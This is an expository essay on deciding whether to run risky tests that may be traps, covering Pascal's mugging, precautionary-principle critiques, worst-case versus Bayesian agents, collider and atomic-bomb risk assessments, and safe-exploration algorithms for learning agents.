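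Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom described how someone could exploit this in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives a version in which a stranger approaches a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The stranger threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a tiny amount of resources. Even if the machine assigns the threat only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, it should hand over the resources.

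*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, for an agent like AIXI, worse threats do not become improbable fast enough to offset their size. AIXI gives less probability to environments with longer programs, but a short program can still produce an enormous loss. For example, "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10" is a short description of a number with about ten billion digits. As programs get longer, the worst losses they can describe grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The agent's expected utility then includes infinitely many terms of −1 or below, so it is either minus infinity or undefined.

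This is true of every policy, including always taking the safe act. Such an agent can't compare refusing the risky test with accepting it, so unbounded losses don't give it a reason to refuse. De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he considers perhaps the most questionable step in his argument. He suggests several ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer environments, but thinks the simplest may be to bound utility.

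### Does caution forbid everything?

Critics of the precautionary principle, which says society should act against serious threats before the science is settled, have raised a similar problem. One version of the principle demands precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) discusses the philosopher Neil Manson's objection that those precautions might also cause a catastrophe. His objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God to avoid the risk of hell. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

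The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same complaint about regulation. If the precautionary principle forbids anything that might threaten health, safety or the environment, it forbids both regulating and not regulating. Our forager could likewise worry that eating the mushroom and going hungry are both deadly.

Bounded utility limits how far the threshold can fall. If no outcome is worth less than −1,000, the agent in the trap example can ignore any warning with a probability below 1/1,011, however terrible the threat. But a bound has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must be "timid", be "reckless", or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Applied to losses, a reckless theory ranks many years of certain suffering as better than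 a minuscule chance of vastly more. A timid theory can rank a disaster as better than a much smaller one that is slightly more likely.

Under expected value theory, a lower bound on value leads to timidity about losses. Suppose that a disaster with n deaths has a loss of

1,000n/(n + 10,000)

The loss never reaches 1,000. A disaster that kills 990,000 people has a loss of 990, and one that kills 99 million has a loss of 999.9. The agent would rather face a 1 percent chance of the larger disaster than a 1.05 percent chance of the smaller one, because the expected loss is 10.0 rather than 10.4. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad.

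Another reply is to weigh the rival warnings against each other. Let r be the probability that the safe act leads to the same disaster. The agent should refuse the new act if

(1 − r)s + rd > (1 − p)u + pd

If a disaster is worth −1,000 and r is 1 in 1,000, the threshold for p rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, so the agent should refuse only if p exceeds r by more than about 0.001. This answers the charge of paralysis, because the agent would have to reject both acts only if it considered each warning alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that Sunstein's objection assumes that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. The dangers were usually unequal in historical cases where regulators ignored early warnings.

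Weighing works less well when the stakes are enormous. If the disaster is worth minus one trillion, a difference of about one in a trillion between p and r can change the decision, and no one can estimate probabilities that precisely. The agent could adopt a rule that some catastrophic risks are small enough to accept. Without such a proviso, according to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, any increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. But the paper also argues that a precautionary principle with either of two kinds of proviso violates a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

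### Grounded and dogmatic refusals

A third reply is to ask what evidence supports the warning, apart from the test that it forbids. Bayesian agents measure the strength of evidence e by how much more likely it is if the act is a trap than if the act is harmless:

odds of a trap after e = odds before × P(e | trap)/P(e | harmless)

Suppose the forager thinks the mushroom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly and feeds some to a mouse. The mouse has a 90 percent chance of dying if the mushroom is deadly to people and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. If the mouse dies, the odds that the mushroom is deadly increase by a factor of 18, and the probability rises to about 1.8 percent. If the mouse survives, the probability falls to about 1 in 9,500. With the payoffs of the trap example and a disaster worth −1,000, the forager should refuse the mushroom if the mouse dies and eat it if the mouse survives.

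An agent with a dogmatic prior can't learn this way, because the ratio is 1 for everything it sees while it obeys. Bounding its utility doesn't help, since its rewards already lie between 0 and 1. It obeys because it thinks punishment is very likely.

We can therefore call a refusal grounded if the agent has obtained, without doing the forbidden act, evidence of danger that would have been less likely if the act were harmless. The agent must also have considered similar evidence about the dangers of refusing, and it should be able to name some observation, short of doing the act, that would make it think the act less dangerous. A refusal is dogmatic if it rests on the prior alone and nothing the agent could observe while refusing would change it.

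Pascal's mugger doesn't give the machine grounds for paying, because a liar who wanted resources would make the same threat. Hearing the threat is therefore weak evidence that it is real. Checking how much evidence supports a warning doesn't establish whether the warning is true, though. A refusal based on evidence may still be mistaken, and an agent choosing between two unmarked doors has to rely on its prior whichever door it avoids.

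Several defenders of precaution also require some kind of evidence. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts his version to "realistic" threats. David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for instance on precedent, analogy or explanatory power, though he allows that a plausible threat may be very unlikely. Turner and Hartzell note that it is hard to say how much evidence is enough. If the standard is too low, every act counts as a threat, but if it is too high, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people want to use it.

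A Bayesian agent needs evidence strong enough to raise p above the threshold, which is lower when the disaster is worse. The agent shouldn't also inflate p because the disaster would be terrible, since the formula already accounts for the size of the disaster through d. The philosopher Hans Jonas urged people to heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss, and some writers have taken this to mean giving more weight to evidence of harm. But an agent that multiplies p by ten when the disaster is worth −1,000 behaves as if the disaster were worth about −10,000.

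### Choosing by the worst case

The Bayesian standard still requires a starting probability, and an agent may have no good reason to choose one. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when the agent assigns it no single probability. One way to represent it is with a set of probabilities. In the trap example, with the disaster again worth 0, the agent might say only that p is between 1 and 30 percent. The new act then has an expected value between 7.7 and 10.89, while the safe act is still worth 10.

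A worst-case agent picks the act with the highest minimum expected value, so here it takes the safe act. It behaves as if p were 30 percent, the top of the range. This rule can be too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on the state of the world. A worst-case agent picks the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

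Gardiner therefore recommends worst-case choice only when the threats are realistic, the agent has no reliable probabilities and cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Others prefer to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded in the same state. In the trap example, refusing has a maximum regret of 1 and taking the new act has a maximum regret of 10, so this rule also favours refusing. But if the new act were worth 25 when harmless, refusing would have a maximum regret of 15, and an agent following the rule would take the new act. The worst-case agent would take it too, because even with p at 30 percent the new act would be worth 17.5. An agent that ignored probabilities and compared only the worst possible outcomes would still refuse,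 because the new act could yield 0.

In 2026, researchers compared worst-case and Bayesian agents in a simulated "trap bandit". The agents repeatedly choose between two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agents don't know at first which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of giving −1,000 on each pull.

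The worst-case agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm yields a reward more often, but does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. Its design comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory that combines Bayesian learning with worst-case choice. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a single probability that the world is risky and take whichever arm has the higher expected reward. Regret is again the loss compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world.

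| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the worst-case agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but no better than the one with the right prior. Thompson sampling did little to correct a wrong prior and still led to catastrophe in 64.5 percent of runs. When most worlds were safe, the worst-case agent had about a hundred times the median regret of the Bayesian agent. The median doesn't reflect the Bayesian agent's rare catastrophes, which lost it about 15 per run on average, but this is still well below the worst-case agent's 39.6.

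The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the dangerous arm. Under these assumptions, the arm that pays more often is better by an average of 0.4 per pull in a safe world and worse by 9.6 in a risky one. The worst-case agent's median regret equals the regret from pulling the dangerous arm once in the mostly risky setting, and from choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in the mostly safe setting.

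With these numbers, a Bayesian agent that looks only at its next reward should avoid the higher-reward arm if it gives risky worlds a probability above 4 percent. An agent that expected 10 percent of worlds to be risky when the true figure was 99 percent would therefore still have avoided that arm, despite its very inaccurate prior. The experiment shows that worst-case choice protects an agent whose prior is on the wrong side of the threshold, but not that worst-case choice is better in general. Whether the protection is worth the reward it gives up depends on how common risky worlds are, which the worst-case agent doesn't estimate.

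A catastrophe in this experiment also isn't a trap in the sense used here, because the agent can switch arms afterwards. And the researchers gave the worst-case agent a well-chosen set of possibilities, in which only the better-paying arm could be dangerous. Suppose we add the possibility that the other arm is the dangerous one. In the worst case, the other arm is now worth 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 per pull and the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, so the agent would prefer the better-paying arm even if 99 percent of worlds were risky in the original way. It can't discount the new possibility as unlikely, so whoever chooses the set has to judge which possibilities are credible enough to include.

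### Refusing even free evidence

Worst-case agents can also turn down evidence that is free and harmless. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

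The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Now suppose the agent can find out which urn the coin picked. Whichever urn it is, it could contain from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3, so an agent that judges bets by their worst case would decline it and get 0. If the agent foresees this, it will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

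The same thing can happen with a possible trap. Suppose the new act comes in two equally common versions, and the agent knows that their probabilities of being a trap add up to 10 percent but doesn't know either probability. Before the agent learns which version it has, p is 5 percent and the new act is worth 10.45. Afterward, p could be anything from 0 to 10 percent, so the new act's worst-case value is 9.9 and the agent takes the safe act, which is worth 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.45 to avoid learning the version.

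*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a similar case in which an agent must guess whether a value is 0 or 1. The agent knows the probability of a 1 at first, but after making an observation it no longer does. If it uses the observation and judges each strategy by its worst case, it can do no better than guess at random. If the original probability was 99 percent, it would have been right 99 percent of the time by ignoring the observation and guessing 1.

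To explain how this fits with Good's theorem, Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in urn Y. If Mrs. Black were in charge, she would want to know which urn it was so that she could bet on X and decline on Y, for an expected value of 1.5. Mr. White would want to know so that he could do the opposite. But neither controls what the committee does after learning which urn it is. The committee chooses by the worst case, so it will decline the bet on either urn, and both members agree that it is better off not knowing.

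The agent could avoid the problem by committing to a plan in advance. If it commits to betting regardless of what it learns, the expected value is 1 under every probability in its set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves that free information never has negative value for a worst-case agent that can commit to ignoring it. In an example where the agent must let its act depend on the information, the information has a value of −0.5. Bradley and Steele assume that the agent can't bind itself and must predict what it will later choose. They compare the agent to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him jump overboard.

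A report that settles the matter completely never harms a worst-case agent, even without a commitment. If p lies between 1 and 30 percent, a perfect report on the new act guarantees an expected value of at least 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 10 = 10.7, compared with 10 without it. Evidence can do harm when it widens the agent's range of probabilities.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility according to every probability in the agent's set. After learning which urn it is, the agent may either bet or decline. For Mrs. Black, learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does, so neither learning nor paying a small amount to avoid it is clearly better. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

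Bradley and Steele also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. Any such rule must leave some acts unranked or violate the independence axiom, which says that a preference for A over B should hold when both are mixed with the same chance of C. Rules that rank every act but violate independence can require an agent to pay to stay ignorant. Leaving acts unranked avoids this but gives the agent less guidance about danger. If the agent knows only that p is between 1 and 30 percent, Bradley and Steele's rule allows it to take the new act or refuse it.

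## What can be learned about a danger without triggering it?

In the trap example, a free and perfect report on the new act is worth 0.8, while finding out by taking the act has an expected loss of 1.2. An agent that refuses the risky test should still look for a safer way to get similar information, as the forager does by feeding the mushroom to a mouse. People facing much larger dangers have relied on calculations and on natural events that resemble the test. Learning theorists have also studied agents that start with acts they know to be safe and expand from there, or that do nothing when a situation is too unfamiliar.

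### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the worry that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Exploding a bomb would settle the question, but nobody would survive to use the result if the atmosphere ignited.

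The physicists did calculations instead. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then worked through the problem in more detail. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945, and a year later Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report.

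The report compares how fast the heated air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which the fragments share with the nuclei around them. Some of the energy passes to electrons, which emit it as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away.

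Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They based the fusion rate on the full size of the nuclei and assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter and is only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, according to their report's abstract (reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). That temperature is over 100 billion degrees, while bombs heat the atmosphere to a few million.

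Pessimistic assumptions protect against bad inputs, but not against a model that leaves something out. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites this as a failure by experts who knew the stakes were high. An error of that size could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, though not the far larger factors at temperatures bombs can reach. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller themselves ended by calling for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

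Some of that support came later from a safe experiment. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that fusion was less frequent than the report had assumed. The disaster depended on this step, which they could test without the danger of testing the whole disaster.

The formula for risky tests requires a probability, which a safety factor doesn't provide. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) recounts that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly gave one. According to a 1959 interview, Compton had decided not to test the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and went ahead because calculations put it slightly lower. With over two billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million risk amounted to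 more than 6,000 expected deaths. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### Evidence from cosmic rays

In the late 1990s, the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory raised a similar fear. Ordinary matter contains two types of quark, and physicists have speculated about "strange matter" that contains a third. If strange matter is stable and a collider can produce a small, negatively charged lump of it, the lump might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the first steps in this scenario, but they also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone.

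Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Suppose that natural collisions so far are equivalent to running a million colliders without a disaster. Then the chance that one more collider causes a disaster is probably below three in a million. If it were higher, a disaster would have had at least a 95 percent chance of happening by now.

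The comparison works only if natural collisions resemble those in the collider. A lump of strange matter that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would be moving fast and might do no harm, while a lump from a collider could be almost at rest. One group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter from these collisions, and it would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The number of exploding stars astronomers observe therefore puts a limit on the danger.

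Bethe also had to explain why an atomic bomb would differ from the Sun, where hydrogen keeps burning. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he pointed out that the Sun's temperature falls gradually from centre to surface, so heat escapes slowly. An underwater bomb would heat only a small volume, and radiation would carry the energy away very quickly.

Kent takes the bounds that two groups of physicists calculated for RHIC's planned ten years of operation and multiplies each by the world's population, then about six billion.

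| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths if the chance equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Number of exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

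The group that used exploding stars called its bound "safe and stringent" and said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to 1 over 50 million decades, so it allows a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Kent argues that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. After he objected, the group that used the Moon removed its reassuring comments about the bounds and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

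Kent also compares the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million per year. Scaling that limit by the number of deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Counting future lives as well lowers the limit to about 10⁻²², if the Earth could support ten billion people for another billion years.

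The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But that product is the term p(s − d) in the formula for risky tests, with the loss measured in lives. Kent accepts that the formula's other term also matters, because the experiment may bring benefits. At a risk of 2 in 100 million, the benefits would have to be worth more than 120 lives. Kent objects that the physicists called the risk negligible instead of arguing that the benefits justified it.

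Others have argued that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks we already face. Kent cites an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. But if nobody can prevent the asteroid, that risk remains whether or not we run the experiment, so it hardly affects which choice is better.

A bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. As Kent stresses, the evidence from the Moon is consistent with a risk of exactly zero. He recommends asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound, which amounts to choosing by the worst case. A Bayesian would also use the theoretical arguments. If she were 99.9 percent sure that theory rules out the disaster, and the main bound from exploding stars would hold even if the theory were wrong, expected deaths would fall from 120 to 0.12. The second condition is doubtful,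 because the physicists used theory to derive the bound.

### Safe records that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed another gap in arguments of this kind. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this does not by itself show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if disasters typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check would find no such disaster in their planet's past.

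Survival counted as evidence for the agent that ran ten trials of a possible trap because that agent existed before the trials and could say how likely it was to survive them under each hypothesis. But nobody was in this position when the Earth formed. If the universe has enough planets, some will have observers whether disasters are common or rare, and all of those observers will find that their own planet has escaped disaster so far.

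Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy is to look at things whose destruction wouldn't have killed us. The solar system's other planets have lasted 4.6 billion years without turning into black holes or strange matter, and many stars are over 10 billion years old. This works unless the destruction of another planet would also have destroyed the Earth, for instance by throwing out more strange matter.

Empty space might be able to collapse into a more stable state. We could never see this happen elsewhere, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and reach us at the same moment as the light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimate how often such disasters happen from the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before the disaster had reached their region. Tegmark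 and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in about a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions would set them off at least a thousand times as often as colliders, they put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. Suppose that asteroids destroy half of all planets in every billion years after they form, and that observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve. Only 4 percent of planets then last long enough to have observers, whether they formed early or late, so the date our planet formed is no evidence of how often asteroids strike. The argument works only for a disaster that can also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting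 loopholes and apply the argument from dates to the collapse of space, which would prevent later planets from forming.

Kent also questions the factor of a thousand. On cautious assumptions, the original safety analysis supports only a factor of ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. With six billion people, expected deaths would rise from 0.006 to 0.6 a year.

### When the safety argument is wrong

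RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in its safety case. For Ord and colleagues, this illustrates a general problem. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if the report's argument is sound, but the people deciding whether to go ahead need the probability overall. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, this is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

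Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Making the first term smaller then makes no practical difference to the overall probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no odds for a disaster involving black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. With his figure as the first term and the same chances of error as before, the overall probability would still be one in a million.

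Nobody knows exactly how often safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but journals also don't retract every paper that contains a serious mistake. Long arguments are especially likely to contain one. The argument based on exploding stars has around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives the whole argument about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

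The trap example shows when errors of this size matter. Suppose the agent thinks the new act has a 20 percent chance of being a trap, then reads an argument that the act is harmless. If the argument is sound, the act is harmless, but a flawed argument would reach the same conclusion whether or not the act is a trap. With a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the probability of a trap falls to 2.4 percent, which is low enough to justify taking the act if the disaster is worth 0. If the disaster is worth −1,000, the agent should take the act only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.4 percent, which is hard to guarantee for any argument.

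Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments like the LHC's is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They think it would be overly bold to assume the chance is that low without further argument.

This part of their case is less convincing, because a flaw in a safety argument isn't itself evidence of danger. An agent that finds one is left with whatever it believed without the argument. The strange-matter disaster, for instance, requires that strange matter be stable, that it form negatively charged lumps, and that a collider be able to make it. An agent that gave each of these steps one chance in ten, assuming the earlier ones, would put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent at most. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument,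 they still found that the risk was very small.

Ord and colleagues don't conclude that people should refuse every test. They weigh rival warnings against each other, as in the reply to Sunstein, and note that not dropping a pencil seems as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the overall probability is still about one in ten million.

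A second, independent argument that a test is safe helps more than a lower risk estimate from the first. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's safety analysis for combining three arguments. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, black holes that didn't evaporate could be harmless when produced by cosmic rays but dangerous in a collider only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and physics suggests that black holes that don't evaporate wouldn't do so. Third, even if both arguments are wrong, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

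If each argument had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance of an error that undermines all three, adding more arguments of the same kind can't bring the chance of total failure below one in 1,000. Independent teams, including some who try to show that the danger is real, are more likely to find shared errors. Kent adds that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part well in advance, and that people should agree on an acceptable risk before they know the results of the analysis.

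### Working outward from safe acts

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have no theory detailed enough for calculations like these. But it may know that a few acts are safe, and what it observes while doing them can show that others are safe too. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, calls this approach the *expanding safety envelope*.

Each hypothesis about the environment comes with a list of acts that would be safe in each situation if the hypothesis were true. An act is safe if it doesn't reduce what a very patient agent can earn in the long run, so a safe act can cause a small, temporary loss. For example, suppose an engineer takes over an old plant with a pressure gauge and two valves, and has three hypotheses about it.

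| Hypothesis | Reading the gauge | Opening valve 1 | Opening valve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pipes are sound | Safe, shows low pressure | Safe, clear water | Safe |
| Only the second pipe is weak | Safe, shows low pressure | Safe, rusty water | Trap |
| Both pipes are weak | Safe, shows high pressure | Trap | Trap |

At first, reading the gauge is the only act that is safe under all three hypotheses, so the engineer starts there. A low reading rules out the third hypothesis. Opening valve 1 is safe under the other two, so the engineer can now open it. If the water runs clear, only the first hypothesis is left, and the engineer can open valve 2 as well. If the water is rusty, only the second is left, and the engineer keeps valve 2 closed because opening it would be unsafe.

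In the general procedure, the agent chooses at random among the acts it knows to be safe until it settles into a set of situations that it keeps revisiting. It learns how its acts work there, discards the hypotheses that don't fit what it has seen, and adds any act that is safe under all the remaining hypotheses to its list of safe acts. It repeats these steps until it has found the best policy or has no new acts to add. The method fails if the agent ever reaches a situation where it knows of no safe act.

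With the expanding envelope, a designer can feasibly work out in advance whether the agent will get stuck. By contrast, finding a Bayes-optimal policy in an environment with traps, or even checking whether a prior is learnable, can take an impractical amount of computation. It is still unclear how much reward the method can guarantee, or how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which it succeeds.

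Requiring every hypothesis to agree that an act is safe makes the method fragile. If the engineer thinks there is even a tiny chance that touching the gauge causes an explosion, no act is safe and the envelope is empty. The engineer could ignore hypotheses with a combined probability of, say, one in 10,000, but would then accept up to that much risk by their own estimate.

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel published an algorithm that lets an agent explore only where it can probably get back. A rover on Mars, for example, might be able to drive down a steep slope but not up again. The agent starts with probabilities for where each action could lead. Before setting out, it plans a route and a way back, and it rejects the route if the chance of returning, averaged over everything it considers possible, is below a level the designer has set. It takes the remaining route it expects to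 learn the most from. It then updates its probabilities, which may make new routes acceptable, and plans again.

The best route that satisfies the designer's rule is too hard to compute in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent may miss some routes that are safe enough, but it never chooses one that breaks the rule. They tested the algorithm on problems that included exploring Martian terrain.

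In effect, the agent runs only tests it expects to recover from. The designer still has to watch how the risks of repeated tests add up. Recovery must also include restoring everything important to how it was, because a rover that returns to base with a broken wheel hasn't recovered.

Later algorithms often rely on a safe act that is always available to the agent. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explain that these methods usually assume that the harm from any one trial is limited and that the safe act's reward exceeds the designer's requirement by a known amount. If the safe act yields a reward of 1 per period and the designer requires an average of 0.9, the agent can use one period in ten for trials that might yield nothing. If a trial could lose 1,000, the agent can run one in only about one in 10,000 periods. If the possible loss has no limit, the agent can't run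 any trials.

The envelope and the rover's algorithm both rely on safe acts giving information about dangerous ones. The gauge is useful because its reading depends on the state of the pipes. The rover can judge an untried slope only if what it has already seen is evidence about the ground ahead. In the trap example and under a dogmatic prior, safe acts give no such information, so the envelope never grows.

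The agent must also be right about the link between the indicator and the danger. If the gauge is stuck on low, the engineer will open valve 1 with misplaced confidence. Safe acts can sometimes expose a bad gauge, but people usually trust an indicator because someone has compared it with the real danger. Feeding a mushroom to a mouse helps the forager only because other people have already learned, perhaps fatally, which mushrooms harm both mice and humans.

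### Choosing when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has already learned a policy for familiar situations and now meets unfamiliar ones. In each round it sees an input, such as a description of the road ahead, and either commits to its policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information about what committing would have done. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent has no mentor to ask.

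In one model, each input is a point in space, with the most familiar input at the centre. Committing there gives a positive reward. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar inputs give similar rewards. An agent can therefore judge danger in advance. If L is 2, committing at a distance of 3 from the centre can lose at most 6. There is no overall limit on losses, but larger losses are possible only on less familiar inputs, farther from the centre.

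Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. They also prove that caution can't always help. Suppose an agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from the centre. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose LT − 1 every time. An agent that always abstains gives up T in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. As with the two doors, no policy can do well in both cases.

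Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent draws a boundary around the centre at a distance of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. This is about 7 for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million.
2. It always abstains when an input is outside the boundary.
3. It divides the space inside into small cubes and keeps a record of its average reward from committing in each one.
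4. It commits in a cube until the record shows that even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is below zero. After that, it always abstains in that cube.

The agent is therefore optimistic about mistakes it can tolerate and pessimistic about the rest. Kosoy similarly recommends optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that can be resolved only with large losses.

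If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret per round shrinks to zero. With inputs of n dimensions, the bound on total regret has two parts:

T^((n+1)/(n+2)), multiplied by a power of ln T and a constant

T × (the share of inputs outside the boundary)

The first part covers the mistakes the agent makes while learning inside the boundary. The exponent rises from 2/3 for n = 1 to 11/12 for n = 10, so learning is very slow when inputs have many features. The second part covers the loss from abstaining. If one input in every R lies beyond a distance of R, an agent with a million rounds will abstain on about 7 percent of them because the inputs are too unfamiliar, even if committing would have been fine.

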